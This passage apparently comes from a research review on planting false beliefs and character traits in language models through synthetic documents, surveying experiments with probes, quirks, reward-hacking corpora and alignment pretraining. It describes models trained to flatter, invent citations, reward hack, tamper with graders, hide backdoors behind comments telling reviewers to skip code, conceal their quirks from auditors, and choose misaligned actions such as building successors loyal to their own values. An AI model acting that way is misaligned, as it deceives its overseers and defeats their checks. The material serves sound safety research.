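They mixed the 40,000 documents for each fact with 40,000 ordinary web pages and finetuned Llama on the mix with low-rank adaptation. Each fact's documents averaged about 500 tokens, totalled about 20 million, and cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Here the finetuning came after Llama's chat training.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

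Wang and colleagues say that a model believes a fact if it acts as though the fact were true in a wide range of contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which replicates some of their results, argues that measurement is the main problem in this research, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs. Slocum and colleagues therefore use three measures of "belief depth", the degree to which a model treats a planted fact like one it learned in pretraining.

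The first is generality, or whether the model uses the false fact when nobody asks about it. The researchers gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked it about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens, and for rough estimates, such as the maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each response better fitted the false fact or the true one.

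The researchers compared the documents with two methods that need less compute, prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the researchers used the best one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights that link a subject to an object, for example replacing 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. They had to break the universe context into single sentences to use AlphaEdit.

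Prompting and training on synthetic documents both produced models that used the false facts in indirect tasks, although results were worse for egregious facts in the practical tasks. Weight editing often planted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent account, and making many more edits didn't reliably help. Models trained only on English documents gave answers in line with the false facts as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean as in English.

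A planted fact can also affect too many other beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model adjusted related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model kept more of the control beliefs but did not always adjust the related ones.

The second measure is robustness. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the planted fact. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregious, and some tried to persuade Claude that it was true.

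Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, which can reason before answering, and found that longer reasoning didn't consistently weaken the planted beliefs. They tried four ways of lengthening the reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false and true claims partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice and still chose 450°F. One possible explanation is that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they believe.

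Models treated egregiously false facts as true in some tasks but not in others. A model trained on documents stating an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They also found a case of a model acting on a claim it would reject. They planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it, then gave the model a system prompt telling it to hide backdoors in its code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it almost always judged the claim false when shown the true and false accounts side by side. Putting the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so the synthetic documents were not necessary here. But the result shows that a model's judgment of a claim does not reliably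 predict whether the model will act on it.

The third measure is internal representation. Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's activations to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. For most facts, the probes classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. However, the probes gave the same result for prompted models, which often dropped the claim when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of robustness.

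In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 unplanted facts. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to tell true from false, then tested it on the remaining one. It caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where the probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text does, and the probe may have detected that instead.

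The engraver who wants any plausible date gives Tern a reason to act against a described value. None of these tests does that. Arguing that cakes bake at 350°F, for example, challenges only what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues list beliefs about values as untested.

### Number, variety and repetition

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to believe the false facts between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000, they reliably gave the false answer to direct questions about subtle errors and events before the end of their training data. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in egregious facts and improve performance on the side-by-side comparison of the two accounts. Hahm and colleagues' 1,000 documents fall below this range, which may partly explain why their descriptions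 had so little effect, though they used other models and tested behaviour rather than facts.

To separate the effect of document variety from that of total exposure, Slocum and colleagues trained the model for the same number of steps on fewer different documents, so that it saw each one more often. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, it would see each about 20 times. Plausible facts were implanted just as well with far fewer documents, but egregious ones were implanted less well. For the claim about reviewers and comments, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000.

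This is consistent with the failure of repeated biographies, because two thousand documents still state the fact in many wordings and settings, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's simplest data set had only one text per person. A moderate number of varied documents seems to be sufficient for a plausible fact, provided the model trains on them enough times.

The variety of the documents most clearly affected how well models used the planted fact indirectly. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate it. The least diverse corpus consisted of 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, all generated from one prompt. Models trained on it answered direct questions about as well as models trained on the most diverse corpus, but did much worse on tests of whether they had connected the fact to the rest of their knowledge.

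In this report's terms, varied paraphrases were enough to make a fact extractable, but making it reliably usable required varied documents. A developer who tested a model only by asking "What does Tern do when it doesn't know?" could miss the difference.

Documents such as memos and articles also worked slightly better than the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text that stated the fact directly. Invented conversations worked as well as documents if the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, and less well if it trained only on the assistant's. Combining documents with a system prompt that asserted the fact did not reliably strengthen belief, and it weakened belief in egregious facts.

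### Consistency, directness and plausibility

To find out what makes a document effective at planting a belief, Slocum and colleagues started with a flawed set. Some documents contradicted the universe context, some only hinted at the planted fact, and some still had placeholders instead of names. Claude then revised the set in several ways, each focused on a different feature. Making the documents consistent with the context, or making them state the fact more directly, substantially increased belief in the fact, while making them more realistic mattered much less.

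A mistake in the original study supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. In June 2025, they found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision was correcting them. After they fixed the mistake, revision still helped, but less. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that one round of revision helped, while a second made no difference or did slight harm.

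For a character, this suggests checking that the documents agree on what Tern does before worrying whether they would pass for real journalism. The check becomes harder as the documents become more varied, because a generator writing a play or a hostile review has more ways to depart from the original description.

The best predictor of success was how plausible a false fact was to the model before training on the synthetic documents. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings predicted the results only weakly. Before training, they also gave the model multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false versions. The probability it assigned to the false version explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most tests (r² near 0.6), although there were only 24 facts.

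If the same holds for descriptions of character, candour should be relatively easy to plant in an assistant, since a candid assistant is easy to imagine. A trait that contradicts everything in the model's training data about AI would need more documents and might not survive scrutiny. A larger model would not necessarily be more resistant, since across open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, the false facts were planted at least as firmly in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

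### Sources that made no difference

Berglund and colleagues' chatbot study found that a model could learn which of two news outlets to believe. Slocum and colleagues expected that credible sources might similarly strengthen belief. They had Claude revise the finished corpus to attribute its claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Belief was about the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

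The two results are compatible because the model had to do different things in the two experiments. In the chatbot study, the two outlets contradicted each other and other training text supported one of them, so the model could predict that text better by relying on the supported outlet. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source labels were useful for prediction in the same way.

Slocum and colleagues' documents all gave the temperature as 450°F, whether they were attributed to a professor or an anonymous writer, so the new training data didn't reward the model for distinguishing between the two. Any effect of a source's credibility had to come from the respect for institutions that the model had learned in pretraining, and 40,000 consistent documents may have made that effect hard to detect. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about cases in which web pages contradict a developer's documents.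 Testing that would require a corpus in which credible and dubious sources contradict each other about the same fact.

### Documents labelled as false

Labelling documents as false reduced the model's belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a sentence describing it as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Another version listed exactly which parts were untrue, and a third introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". When asked directly, the model easily identified the labelled documents as untrustworthy, but it still learned their content.

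Training a model on an explanation of the method did not protect it either. The researchers trained one on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about how synthetic documents change beliefs, then planted the false facts as before, and its belief in them was just as strong.

The belief did not form when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with conversations that began with a system prompt. The prompt presented the false account, said it was false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without the prompt, the trained model did not give the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents weakened the belief but did not fully prevent it.

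Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested stronger labels on Qwen3 8B, with warnings both before and after each document. Two of the test cases came from Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect "negation neglect". In one, the singer Ed Sheeran wins the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The figures show how often the trained model treated the content as false:

| Training | Ed Sheeran | An invented dentist | 24 invented novelists | 50 other inventions |
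|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as false | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No labels, with altered weight updates | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

Labels gave no consistent benefit. In the last row, a small additional network altered the updates that the documents made to the model's weights. Penman had trained this network on other documents so that models learning through it would answer as if someone had told them the content was fictional. A model can therefore learn both a claim and that it is fictional, but ordinary training on labelled documents did not achieve this. Penman tested the method only with low-rank adaptation on this one model, and the method stopped working when the learning rate was lower than the one used to train the network.

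The problem extends to behaviour. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found that a model trained on demonstrations of misbehaviour marked as forbidden adopted it almost as readily as one trained on the same demonstrations unmarked. A developer might want a cautionary tale in which an assistant invents a date and a mason carves it in stone. These results suggest that a warning at the top would not be a reliable safeguard if most of the text showed the invention succeeding. It would be safer for the story itself to show why inventing the date was wrong.

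*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* trained Qwen3-32B on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true when doing so was harmless, but much less when it would harm the user. When the same statement appeared only in the prompt, the model didn't adopt the claim at all.

This looks like a description of a character shaping the character's conduct, but it could also be negation neglect, in which a model learns a claim and ignores the part that calls it false. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by attributing the same false belief to a different model. If Qwen3 still adopted the belief, the description of Qwen3 could not be the cause.

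### Traces of narrow training

A model trained on a corpus where half the documents concern one fact can mention that fact too often. Slocum and colleagues planted a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, in which the drug won unanimous approval. A model trained this way may bring up Relyvrio when a user asks about careers in health policy. Without countermeasures, models often mentioned their planted facts when answering distantly related questions.

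The researchers used the 40,000 web pages to reduce unwanted mentions of the planted facts. They also put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document and left it out of the training loss. The model learned to predict the document after the marker, but not to produce the marker itself, so it could learn the fact without learning to raise it everywhere. Together, these greatly reduced the unwanted mentions while only slightly weakening the models' belief in the facts. The models still mentioned the facts somewhat more often than the original model did, and when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, they often revealed the planted ones.

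The preoccupation is also visible in a model's activations when it reads unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 random web texts to models before and after finetuning and calculated

δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the original model's activation at token j and h′ⱼ is the finetuned model's. They did this for only the first five tokens of each text. For a small model trained on the false baking advice, the words most closely associated with δ included "culinary". When they added a scaled-up δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about cake.

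The tests covered 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. An AI investigator with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models, and specific details more than 30 times as well.

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the bias. Every document in such a corpus shares a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always favouring that subject. When they removed the bias from the activations, the models predicted their finetuning data less well and unrelated text better, as one would expect from overfitting.

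Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the bias but sometimes weakened the learning too. Slocum and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they reduced the corpus from 40,000 documents to 8,000, which made the planted fact less intrusive but also less firmly believed. Keeping 8,000 documents and adding more web text made the fact less intrusive while preserving belief, but required much more computation.

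The same bias could distort experiments on character. A model finetuned on little except documents about Tern might behave like Tern partly because training has pushed all its activations in that direction. If the developer instead mixed the same documents into the pretraining data, this constant push might disappear and the model might behave less like Tern.

Training a model on a single false fact can also do damage that is harder to notice. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested whether versions of Qwen3 8B could still tell real things from invented ones, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability. A model trained on documents about thousands of different facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact, kept most of it. When given new false facts in its prompt, that model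 acted on them without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. It gave way more easily than the single-fact models when users pushed back. All the models scored about the same as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed that some had become worse at recognising fiction.

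## Planted quirks and behavioural profiles

A model that has learned a false oven temperature gives bakers different advice, but a description of Tern has to change how the model itself tends to act. Researchers have tested this with dispositions that a model would not normally have, such as a love of acacia trees or a habit of cheating on tasks. If such a disposition appears after training on documents, ordinary chat training is unlikely to explain it.

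### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues trained several of Anthropic's pretrained models on their two opposed sets of documents, in which Claude either always or never reward hacks, then gave the models tasks that mildly invited cheating. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a classifier checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down its faults. The prompt's example conversations, included to show the models how to respond, contained no reward hacking.

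| Model | Before the documents | After "never reward hacks" | After "always reward hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, from an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The documents could make reward hacking more or less frequent without demonstrating it. Two other models in the series were exceptions. The "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in the L model, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in the S model, which often failed to stay on task. The percentages also count some innocent replies as reward hacking. For example, one criterion was whether a description of a painting used pretentious language, but the task had asked for sophisticated language.

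The models' written reasoning changed in a way a developer might not want. The share of XL's responses that included reasoning about how to maximise reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the "always" documents, but it also rose to 2.2% after the "never" documents. Some of the "never" documents had explained that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, so the model apparently learned to think about reward as well as behave better. Models can also learn from the reasons a document gives, so if documents explained that Tern is honest because honest answers get high ratings, the model might learn to aim for ratings.

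Hu and colleagues then gave Haiku more realistic post-training, using either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies, but never one after the other. Each method removed almost all of the increase in deception and in attempts to tamper with the code that grades a programming task. The tampering attempts had already been rare, at 0.09% of responses after the "always" documents and 0.02% without them.

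Milder effects sometimes survived, such as a tendency to agree with the user's politics. After reinforcement learning, models trained on the "never" documents still reward hacked less than the others, but supervised training erased this difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own replies, which may already reflect the documents, whereas supervised training uses replies from other sources.

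An effect that post-training hides may also return. In another experiment, after supervised training had reduced reward-seeking reasoning to a low level in every model, Hu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning that rewarded both cheating and honest solutions. All the models cheated more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. As in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with German film reviews, the description mattered most once later training rewarded the behaviour.

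Hu and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and they used a large amount of data. The "never" set contained 92 million tokens and the "always" set 150 million, all placed at the end of pretraining, though most of the change came within the first 59 million. Training on the documents also made the models somewhat less capable.

### Quirks from documents and from conversations

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used both descriptions and demonstrations to plant the same dispositions. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 quirks, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or withholding information from people who might harm animals. For each quirk, they trained one version on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the quirk, an approach inspired by an earlier study by Marks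 and colleagues. They trained another on 6,000 conversations, half meant to demonstrate the quirk and half ordinary chats. In the tests, a system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4 but did not mention the quirk.

For all 14 quirks, models trained with either method showed the quirk more than the original Llama did in 50 test scenarios designed to bring it out. Training on documents can therefore produce a wide range of behaviours in a large model, at least when the prompt gives the character's name.

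However, these scores can't show which method produces stronger quirks, because by the time of the final measurements even the models trained on documents had also been trained on demonstrations. All the models had gone through further training to stop them from admitting their quirks, and this training included 1,000 conversations that demonstrated the quirk, so that the models would not lose it.

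Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before the further training, models trained on documents admitted their quirk in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. This fits the idea that a description teaches a model to talk about a habit, whereas a demonstration mainly teaches it to perform the habit. The more effective version of the further training penalised admissions directly and reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, but the quirks remained. A developer therefore can't rely on asking Tern about its habits, because later training can change the answer without changing the habit.

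### When one trait brings out another

A developer can describe many more traits than it can demonstrate. Suppose documents describe Tern as candid about what it doesn't know and careful with irreversible actions, but the example conversations show only the candour. It would help the developer a great deal if training on those conversations also made Tern careful.

Hahm and colleagues tested this with three invented characters, each with two traits. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends for its company. After training models on documents about a character, they finetuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that demonstrated only the character's first trait, and measured how often the second appeared.

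| Training | Replies showing the second trait |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Examples of the first trait only | 0% |
| Documents, then examples of the first trait | 23–93% |
| Documents, then examples of a similar trait that no document described | 0–10% |

A model trained on documents about Ducky, and then only on duck-like explanations of science, began advising users to let their friendships go. Rescoring the same replies with two other judge models gave nearly the same rates.

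The last row of the table, which covers only Qwen3.5-9B, suggests that whether the model shows the second trait depends on which trait the examples show. In Acaciawl's case, the documents may explain this result. Hahm and colleagues had instructed the generator to write that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia, and a model trained to prefer cats could have followed that rule. But the instructions for Ducky contained no such rule, and the model still discouraged friendships in 0% of replies when the examples explained science like a classroom teacher and in 4% when they explained it like Mickey Mouse.

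Traits could even spread between documents. Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that linked each character's second trait to a third, without using the character's name. For instance, the documents stated that whoever loves acacia trees also has the city of Gumi as a favourite. No document linked owls to Gumi. After training on examples about owls, the model named Gumi as its favourite city every time. The third traits for Quanquer and Ducky appeared in 71% and 64% of replies.

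This is surprising, because the models in Balesni and colleagues' study could not combine new facts from separate documents unless they wrote out the steps. One difference is that those models had to produce one exact name. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the examples may have pushed the model towards a cluster of associated traits without the model having to work out a conclusion. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work.

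The effect did not always work in reverse. Examples of the second trait brought out the first in 100% of replies for Acaciawl and 97% for Quanquer, but 0% for Ducky. The examples of Ducky discouraging friendships were in ordinary prose, so they may have taught the model not to sound like a duck. If so, example conversations can train away a described trait by leaving it out. If a developer describes Tern as warm but demonstrates its candour in curt replies, the model might lose its warmth.

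An instruction in the system prompt to show the first trait was often enough to bring out the second, without any examples. The second trait appeared in 45–56% of replies on average, depending on the character, and never appeared when the model had not trained on the documents. The rate varied with the wording of the instruction, ranging from 21% to 62% across three prompts for Quanquer. The model had evidently learned from the documents which traits belong together, even though it showed none of them until something prompted the first.

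Such generalisation is useful if all the described traits are good, and Anthropic tries to use it in training Claude. But it also means harmless examples can bring out a harmful trait that earlier tests missed. Hahm and colleagues were able to prevent this because they already knew which trait to remove. Training the model against the second trait beforehand reduced it to 0%.

### Documents that describe the users

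Documents about an assistant usually describe its users too. *Social Priors* tested whether those descriptions affect a model's conduct. The researchers took 1,625 realistic uses of AI and wrote four matched sets of documents about them, changing only the users' usual motive. In one scenario, a brand strategist asks an assistant to analyse competitors, either to help a struggling cooperative of artisans (the prosocial set) or to manipulate a competitor's clients (the antisocial set). In the third set, users pursue their own legitimate goals, and in the fourth they just want to finish the task. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B separately on about 12,000 documents from each set, using three random seeds per set.

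They tested the models with a trust game, in which the model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player can return some of it. When the other player was a person who had exploited ten previous partners, the antisocial model sent an average of $0.08 and the prosocial model $4.30. The antisocial model sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return, so it had not become reluctant to send money in general. The prosocial model's generosity is not clearly better, since the person's record gave it good reason to keep its money.

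The antisocial model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Yet it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 rather than 0.03 on a scale from refusal (0) to full assistance (1). It may have helped more because many antisocial documents show an assistant helping people exploit others, which could teach the model that assistants do this.

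A fishing simulation tested cooperation among five agents sharing a lake that started with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so each agent could catch 10 tons a month without depleting the lake.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 |
| Five prosocial models | 6 of 15 | 9.3 |
| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
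| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |
| Four original, one trained on antisocial documents with descriptions of assistants' behaviour suppressed | 0 of 15 | 2.9 |
| Four original, one trained on texts about misaligned AI | 5 of 15 | 6.8 |

In its first month, the antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons and always privately planned to mislead the others. The last two rows test whether the agent was copying descriptions of bad assistants. The fish ran out just as reliably when the documents said little about how assistants behave, which suggests that the descriptions of people were enough.

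Five prosocial models did worse than five original ones, perhaps because document training generally damaged the models. The trained models sometimes produced fragments of articles instead of valid moves, and a short round of reinforcement learning only partly fixed this. Comparing the prosocial and antisocial models with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original.

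The researchers also trained models on emotional stories of good and bad luck to check whether a gloomy tone could explain the results. These models did not become suspicious of users, but they produced no meaningful results in the fishing simulation, so tone remains a possible factor there. Most of the main findings held for a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, although five original OLMo models exhausted the lake in half their runs.

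Making antisocial documents 1% of the training tokens, with web text as the rest, was enough to change the model's beliefs. It endorsed antisocial claims about users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. Measuring beliefs alone would have missed a difference in behaviour between models trained on these documents and those trained on the antisocial set that contained little about assistants. Both sets produced the same 64.4%, but models trained on the second set sent an unfamiliar person $5.41, compared with $4.38 for the original set.

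The antisocial model distrusted other people and also behaved like the exploitative users in its documents. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar transfer from stories about people. After training on stories in which human helpers became harmful when insulted, the assistant also became harmful when insulted. These stories show the behaviour in dialogue, so they are closer to demonstrations by another character than to descriptions. But both studies suggest that a developer should check how everyone in the documents behaves. A story in which Tern patiently serves a dishonest client might also teach the model some of the client's dishonesty.

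### Gains that disappeared on retesting

All these experiments depend on scoring behaviour correctly, often with another model as judge. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) shows how easily the scores can mislead. Sadasivan tried to train models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their own work and acknowledge uncertainty. The attempt failed, but the models learned by imitating larger models' answers rather than from descriptions, so the failure is not evidence against training on documents.

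Two early gains in a 0.6-billion-parameter model disappeared when Sadasivan checked them. In the first results, the model had improved from 14.6% to 29.9% on a coding test and gained 33.9 points on a measure of how appropriately it handled uncertainty.

The coding test had cut off answers after 512 tokens, which mainly penalised the original model. With a limit of 1,024, the original model scored 36.0% and the trained one 28.0%. The uncertainty test had used different judging prompts for the two models, and the judge had counted hedging phrases as good judgement even when they were inappropriate. With identical prompts, the original model scored 12.39 out of 25 and the trained one 12.07.

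The trained model had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it was no better at reconsidering. When told that its first answer was wrong, it corrected the answer 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. The share of required facts in the largest model's answers about French cooking also fell, from 45.2% before training to 37.9% afterwards, although the training examples contained the right facts.

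Other apparent successes also failed when retested. Sadasivan tried to change the behaviour of two models by weakening some of their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The only promising result disappeared when Sadasivan repeated the experiment with a different random seed. A probe of the models' activations scored 0.683 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.516 on new prompts.

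A test of Tern's candour could go wrong in the same ways. A judge that looks for admissions of ignorance would give a perfect score to a model that answers every question with "I don't know". The test therefore needs questions that the model can answer as well as ones it can't, and it should count how often the model fails to give an answer it could have given. The versions trained with and without the documents also need the same prompts, length limits and judge. Using several judges, as Hahm and colleagues did, reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but all of them might reward cautious wording. That was a smaller risk for Hahm and colleagues, because it is easier to tell whether a model has named the owl as its favourite animal than whether it was right to express doubt.

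## Stories of well-behaved and misbehaving AI in pretraining

Researchers trained models to flatter, reward hack and love owls after those models had already been trained on much of the web. Web text includes a lot about AI, from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model could learn from these texts how an AI behaves, then behave that way when its prompt identifies it as an AI. In a 2025 essay, the researcher Alex Turner called this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct such as deceiving developers, seeking power or resisting shutdown.

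In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by pretraining models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. Documents about well-behaved AI greatly changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model on some of the same documents. The effect mostly disappeared in conversations and in tasks the model carried out by itself.

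### Fifteen million documents

Tice and colleagues first built their test by having Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers the model being tested two actions. For example, the model is designing its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow the developers' goals. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as more resources or a lower risk of shutdown. Claude wrote another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety.

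Six language models then wrote documents about the situations in the article questions. On average, each situation has about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and passages of science fiction, and they explain why the AI acted as it did and rejected the alternative. The two sets contain almost 15 million documents and about 11 billion tokens. None of the documents covers the textbook questions.

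The models have 6.9 billion parameters. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the test format familiar. One model trained on this data alone, and another trained on a version filtered to remove most text about AI. Tice and colleagues added the positive documents for a third model and the negative ones for a fourth. In each case, the added documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages.

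The researchers measured

P(misaligned action | situation, "You are an AI")

and averaged it over eight versions of the prompt, four layouts with the two options in both orders. A model that ignored the content of the options would score about 50%.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% |
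| Positive documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% |
| Positive documents at the very end | 1% | 1% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Negative documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Negative documents at the very end | 74% | 68% |

The positive documents worked almost as well on the textbook questions, even though they never described the situations in those questions. The negative documents had a much smaller effect when Tice and colleagues spread them through all of training, and no effect on the textbook questions.

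The model trained on ordinary data scored 45%, which is close to 50%, so it had only a weak preference between the two kinds of action. Training on web text about AI had not made it reliably choose misconduct. The positive documents may have worked partly by giving the model a consistent way to choose between options it would otherwise have chosen about equally often.

The best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment comes from the negative documents added late, which led models to choose the misaligned action in most of the textbook situations. The first public draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported a similar result, in which adding a smaller set of negative documents during midtraining only raised misaligned choices on the article questions from 41% to 61%. The weaker effect in the later version's main experiment is therefore probably due more to when the documents appeared in training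 than to any change in their content.

The researchers trained only once per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time. Their error estimates cover differences between prompts but not between runs. The 36-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs, but the 6-point rise from the negative documents could be.

### Removing text about AI

If bad examples make models worse, a developer might try to remove them. Tice and colleagues tried this with a filter that flagged any document containing certain terms, such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models", or combining a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other text from the same corpus.

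The model trained on filtered data made fewer misaligned choices on both sets of questions, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, including a report on a public discussion about the ethics of military AI. The experiment therefore shows an effect of removing text about AI in general, and removing the negative stories may account for only part of that effect. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers were closer to random, perhaps because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

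Adding positive documents had a larger effect than filtering, even though the training data also included all the usual stories about dangerous AI. Many of the positive documents show an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the filtered data contained almost nothing about such choices. Using both methods reduced misaligned choices to 4%, from 9% with the positive documents alone, but this advantage mostly disappeared after post-training. O'Brien, one of the researchers, later said they had not made filtering a central recommendation because its benefit was comparatively modest.

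### What survives later training

All the models then went through the same post-training. They trained first on 2.15 million conversations, including about 110,000 to 150,000 safety examples, and then with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better of two replies relative to the worse one. The safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users, so they did not directly teach the models what to do in the test.

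| Documents | After post-training | With a prompt calling the model "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 34% |
| Positive, throughout | 13% | 9% |
| Positive, midtraining only | 24% | 14% |
| Positive, at the very end | 15% | 9% |
| Negative, throughout | 27% | 21% |
| Negative, midtraining only | 45% | 42% |
| Negative, at the very end | 46% | 43% |

These figures are for the article questions. The positive documents still made a clear difference, although some of their effect had worn off.

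Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of training, gives most of the benefit. Before post-training, it gives the full benefit with at most a tenth of the documents. After post-training, midtraining alone preserved about half of the improvement when the prompt contained only instructions for answering, and about four-fifths when the prompt also described the model as helpful, honest and harmless. Adding documents at the very end preserved about nine-tenths of the improvement without that description.

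Timing may not explain this last result. The midtraining and final-stage models trained on the same 500 million tokens of documents, but these made up 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the final stage. The final stage also restarted the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the weights, at a high value. An experimenter could separate the effects of timing, concentration and update size by adding the same documents at a 1% share at several points in training.

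The model that read negative documents throughout chose the misaligned action less often after post-training than the model trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early familiarity with bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The same documents had the opposite effect when they came late, and no one has explained why. The model that read them throughout had also become less misaligned early in midtraining, although the share of negative documents had not changed.

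The draft claimed that the effects of the documents would return if later training disturbed a finished model. After further training on multiple-choice and Python questions, some models seemed to go back to the level of misalignment they had before post-training. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with much more data, and they wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the later version, the models' misalignment stayed roughly at its post-training level after about 730 million tokens of such training.

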